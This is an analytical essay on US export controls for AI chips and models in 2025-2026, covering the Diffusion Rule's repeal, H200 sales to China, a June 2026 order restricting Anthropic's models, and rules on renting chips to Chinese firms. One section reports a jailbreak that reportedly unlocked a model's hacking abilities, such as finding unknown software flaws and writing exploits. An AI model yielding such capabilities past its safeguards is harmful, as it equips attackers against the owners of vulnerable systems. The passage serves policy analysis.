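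The unenforced rule also caused confusion about China. When BIS wrote it, the agency moved a 2023 control on selling advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or embargoed countries to a different part of the export regulations. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the older control had lapsed too, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS did not answer in public guidance until 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that the control still applied wherever the subsidiary was located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). The decision to stop enforcing the rule was meant to free sales to friendly countries, but for about a year it also put in doubt a control that both administrations wanted.

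BIS finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a regulation mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of chips. BIS stated in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule "has never been enforced". According to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), the regulation removed the worldwide licence requirement, the exceptions for tier 1 buyers and small orders, the country allowances, the limits on validated operators, and the control on model weights.

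The control on model weights had been the provision most clearly aimed at frontier risk. BIS deleted it in the same document where it warned that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, so it can hardly have deleted the control because it thought such models were harmless.

Two parts of the 2025 rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026): the exception for companies that make or develop chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule over chips made abroad. BIS had given up rationing chips to most of the world, but it kept the legal means to add countries to its controls whenever it chose, and it added five that day.

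## US controls after the tiers, June 2025 to December 2026

On 23 July 2025, ten weeks after BIS stopped enforcing the tiers, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which opened by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The White House wanted to sell the whole American "stack", from chips and cloud services to models and applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. An executive order issued the same day directed the Commerce Department to set up a programme in which groups of American companies would propose packages for particular countries. The government would then support the packages it chose with finance and diplomacy.

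The programme restricted nobody. It pursued the US-lead reason by exporting more, as David Sacks had urged in Riyadh.

The plan also covered frontier risks, but not as a reason to limit exports to friendly countries. The White House warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and other weapons. It recommended that the government test frontier models in partnership with their developers, and that laboratories selling synthetic DNA screen their customers. Screening is a more direct precaution against a novice making a pathogen than a limit on Polish chip imports, because a careful DNA supplier can stop the novice whichever model he used. Screening would do nothing about a model that a developer declined to submit for testing.

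To counter chip diversion, the White House recommended exploring ways to verify the location of chips and monitoring the countries where diversion was most likely. BIS drew up a list of such countries sixteen months later, but in the meantime it relaxed the controls on China.

### H200 sales to China

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times in 2025. In April it required licences for the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July it agreed to grant them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The government would receive 25% of the revenue, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

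The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026, a year to the day after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but larger and faster memory. The GB300, with a TPP of about 60,000, stayed under the presumption of denial.

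An applicant had to meet several conditions:

- Its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales could not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from every shipment.

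The laboratory had to confirm that the chips were exactly as fast as the seller had stated, which would stop a seller from shipping a better chip under an older chip's name. The tests were unrelated to AI safety.

BIS wrote that US policy recognised the need to maintain America's "technological superiority". It said it intended the conditions to keep the buyer's country from exceeding the computing capabilities or supply of the United States. Its explanation did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or accidents. The conditions match the stated aim well, since allowing China one chip for every two for the United States preserves a US lead at any quantity.

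The same ratio is a poor way to limit frontier risk. If Nvidia had shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, it could have applied to sell 50,000 in China. Those 50,000 chips would provide as much computing power as the standard cap allowed Poland, enough to train a model at BIS's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

Selling the H200 to Chinese developers helps them catch up in AI, because it is much better than the chips they can get at home. A defender of the sales could argue that they also protect the American lead in the long run, because they take customers from Huawei while the best American chips remain out of China's reach.

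The requirement that H200s enter the United States before going to China is easier to explain as a source of revenue than as a security measure. Most H200s come from Taiwan. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faced a presumption of denial, but an identical chip could win approval if it entered the United States first. Baker McKenzie connected this to a 25% tariff that the government charged on such chips when they arrived, which gave the president his share of the revenue. The detour had some security purpose, because the laboratory tests also had to take place in the United States, but BIS could have accepted tests elsewhere.

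The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries, and did not explain why it treated them more strictly than operations in China. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but would probably be refused one for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, where the Chinese army would find it harder to take control of the chips.

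### The abandoned replacement and the May guidance

BIS sent a replacement for the tiers to the White House in February 2026 but withdrew it in March. Press reports that month described a draft under discussion that would have required licences to export chips to most of the world. Small orders would have faced light checks, while approval of the largest would have depended on security assurances or on investment in the United States.

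Officials would thus have sorted buyers mainly by order size and made the kind of bargaining used in the Gulf deals a general procedure. Closer checks on large orders could have reduced diversion. A foreign government's investment in an American data centre would have strengthened the US lead but would not have made clusters abroad any safer.

On 31 May BIS issued guidance that companies with Chinese parents still needed licences for advanced chips, wherever the companies were located. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz that the requirements had "been in place since 2023".

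The guidance closely fits the aim of preventing diversion, but the requirement applied only to buying chips, so a Chinese company could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

### The order to Anthropic, June 2026

Twelve days later, the Commerce Department restricted the use of an AI model over the internet, which BIS had left unrestricted in every country in January 2025. On the evening of Friday 12 June, it barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Kahn (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

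The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the fullest account of the reasons. It cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers who found it could reportedly use the model's full hacking abilities, including finding previously unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

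In January 2025, BIS inferred danger from the amount of computation used in training. The frontier-risk reason was more concrete in June 2026, when officials were reacting to a report about what particular models could do for someone who got past their safeguards.

Anthropic disputed that the report showed anything alarming. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly.

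Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and the government did not publish its evidence. If the company was right that competing models could do the same, an order covering only Anthropic's models would have done little to reduce the danger. But if the jailbreak exposed abilities that no other public model had, a quick suspension was reasonable even before officials fully understood it. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that no developer could meet a standard that ruled out even narrow jailbreaks.

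#### Why the order covered every foreigner

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, an order telling one company that it needs a licence for exports that other companies can still make without one. Just Security, a legal forum, said officials normally send such letters privately to warn exporters about particular customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. It called this letter's breadth unprecedented and a remarkable contrast with the administration's earlier "hands off" approach.

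Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence agencies in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for fearing such diversion, but found no precedent for using this second power to restrict all foreign persons worldwide.

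The order's grounds don't match the danger well. A jailbroken model that can break into a bank is as useful to a criminal in the United States as to one in Norway, and neither has to be working for Chinese intelligence. Export law gave the department power over only the Norwegian, but the order stopped both, only because Anthropic couldn't quickly tell them apart.

It was also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. In three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that access to software over the internet was not an export if the customer received no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

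#### Allies and the end of the order

No ally was exempt. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) listed Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy among the countries affected, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. All six had been in tier 1. Poland had complained in January 2025 that it was treated worse than Germany, but German and Polish companies were now treated the same.

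The European Commission responded within two days. According to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), it objected to an "Americans-only" order that locked Europeans out. The complaint resembled the Commission's January 2025 statement that the EU was not a security risk. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported that European and Canadian leaders worried more broadly that arbitrary American regulations could cut off projects relying on American AI.

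That worry is evidence against the view that the order was meant to protect the US lead. The administration had spent a year urging other countries to build on American technology, and the order gave them a good reason not to. An official who cared only about American dominance would have kept the foreign customers and asked Anthropic to fix the problem quietly. The order makes more sense if officials believed the danger was real, even if they misjudged it.

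On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Such organisations can use a model that finds software flaws to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. BIS had promised in the preamble to the Diffusion Rule that staged diffusion would allow time for safety work, and this was a case of someone using that time. But the approved organisations were American, so a French power company had to wait even though it may run much of the same software.

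The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. His "now" implies that the risk had fallen, whereas Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding.

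Lutnick's "diversion" is a strange word for the problem, because a jailbreak lets a permitted user do something forbidden. His wording reflects the legal ground in the June letter, which was about access for foreign intelligence agencies. Officials had acted because of a model's capabilities, but they still had to describe the problem as one of access.

| | Control on weights, January 2025 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
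|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with at least 10²⁶ operations | A reported way round a model's safeguards |
| What needed a licence | Copying the weights to another country or a foreign company | Any use by a foreign person |
| Developers covered | All developers of large closed models made with US technology | Anthropic |
| Companies from favoured countries | Exempt if they stored the weights securely | Not exempt |
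| Foreign employees of the developer | Exempt if permanent and the company was based in tier 1 | Covered, until an exemption for Mythos 5 on 26 June |
| What happened | BIS never enforced it | The department withdrew it after 18 days |

Developers could calculate in advance whether the January 2025 control applied, but it relied on the number of operations, which is weak evidence that a model can break into computers. The June order was based on better evidence of danger, but no developer could have predicted what would trigger it or end it. Mayer Brown suggested a middle course, in which BIS would identify the technical features that worried it and publish a control on any model that had them. BIS would then treat competitors alike, and developers would know what to test for.

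### Renting chips to Chinese companies

On 16 November 2026 BIS returned to chips with a rule addressing the gap that the May guidance had left. The rule appeared as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping in China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), and took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

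Under the main provision, sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In practice, these are mostly Chinese companies. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

The control doesn't apply below a limit of about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s, which would fit in three Nvidia racks. By the conversion used earlier for data centres, 760 H100s need about 1 MW. ByteDance was expecting to lease 628 MW in Malaysia, about 600 times the limit.

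At the rate assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but they could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. The limit should therefore prevent Chinese companies from training frontier models at a foreign data centre without a licence. They could still train smaller models there, and several sites below the limit could run finished models for customers.

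A company that spread its rentals across twenty sites, with 700 H100s at each, could still exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster explained that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those that share work and data over a network as if they were one. Sites that trained one model together would very probably count as linked. The rule also covers changes of use, so the owner of a data centre that starts with Thai customers needs a licence before switching to Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

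BIS regulated the supply of chips to the data centre instead of declaring remote use itself an export, as the Commerce Department had done in June. This makes the control easier to defend legally, but Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable".

BIS described the danger as the training or running of models that could support military and intelligence activities. Its examples included weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The Diffusion Rule's preamble had named the same dangers, but this time BIS worried about them only in connection with companies from embargoed countries. The new limit on rented computing power would not cover a terrorist group renting chips through a Brazilian front company unless the front company had a parent company in one of those countries.

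BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it thought they did not pose the same threat. TikTok's owner could therefore rent many chips to recommend videos. The exemption shows that BIS was not trying to deprive Chinese companies of computing power for its own sake. But a company could switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model within hours, and the data-centre operator would have to notice the change.

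### Licences for five countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS said these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the sale. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

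Morrison Foerster noted that BIS also restored its licence requirements for countries on the lists used in October 2023. The resulting controls still sort countries into groups.

| Destination | January 2025 rule | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan | No licence for companies based in tier 1 | No licence for ordinary buyers |
| Poland, Portugal, India | Small orders free, then a country cap or validated status | No licence for ordinary buyers |
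| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | The same as Poland | Licence, unless the buyer is American and the seller reports the sale |
| Saudi Arabia | The same as Poland | Licence |
| The UAE | The same as Poland | No licence for the government and approved companies |
| China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 sent from the United States |

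"Ordinary buyers" in the table excludes both companies with Chinese parents and data centres that rent those companies large amounts of computing power, because both groups need licences everywhere.

Tier 2 had covered more than a hundred countries in January 2025, but the new BIS list, based on diversion, named five. It left out Portugal and Poland, where nobody had produced evidence of missing chips. The inclusion of Malaysia and Singapore is easy to explain, since smugglers had reportedly used both and the cloud company Megaspeed was based in Singapore. Tang's Associated Press report, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (2026), said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast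 Asia* (2026) described the rule as an attempt to close a loophole used by Chinese companies.

Brazil is harder to explain, because the known smuggling routes run mainly through Asia. Carnegie had warned in 2025 that smugglers might move to Latin America if Washington restricted Southeast Asia, so BIS may have been trying to prevent that. It may also have been concerned about remote use, since TikTok had announced a large data centre in the state of Ceará, but the new limit on rented computing power already applies everywhere, including Brazil.

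The UAE's absence from the list is the best evidence that BIS did not sort countries by diversion alone. Despite the presence of Chinese technology companies and a report of smuggling there, BIS had stopped requiring licenses for the UAE's government and for approved companies in July, for reasons that had more to do with Iran and investment than with diversion. A country with the same record but less money and no part in the war might well have been the sixth on the list.

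The exemption for American buyers also goes beyond what is needed to prevent diversion. Washington can punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one, so it has some reason to trust American companies more, and they must still obey the limit on renting to Chinese customers. But a Japanese or German company building in Johor also needs a licence, however good its security, whereas the Diffusion Rule had offered universal validated status to companies from any tier 1 country. Oracle, whose plans in Malaysia were likely to exceed the old 7% limit, can now import as many chips as it likes if the seller reports them, while its Malaysian competitor YTL must ask BIS for permission. If the administration's only aim had been to stop smuggling, it could have offered the exemption to any operator that passed an inspection.

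Another change affects companies that design their own chips. Factories such as TSMC's must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless its designer qualifies for an exception or other evidence shows otherwise. BIS gave designers in countries that need licences fewer ways to overcome this presumption. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips through a front in Singapore. It also hinders genuine Singaporean or Brazilian designers, whose chips might one day give their countries an alternative to Nvidia.

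Alongside the requirements, BIS threatened countries that tolerated evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in US export law. The Diffusion Rule had mainly offered governments rewards for protecting chips, such as a doubled cap. Threats may work better on a government that profits from tolerating evasion, but they are less suited to one that wants to stop it and lacks inspectors.

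Singapore responded carefully, with two ministries saying they were studying the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, quoted a government spokesperson as saying that the country took its reputation seriously and did not condone companies using their association with it to break or get round other countries' laws. Its ministers had said nearly the same in early 2025. Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) thought the rule could damage the region's reputation and dampen its plans for AI, though the article also presented it as a chance to strengthen oversight.

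In 2025 Singapore had at least one advantage over Poland, because it knew what the US government suspected. It could inspect data centres, investigate who owned the companies buying servers, and prosecute people who lied about where chips were going, as it had already begun to do.
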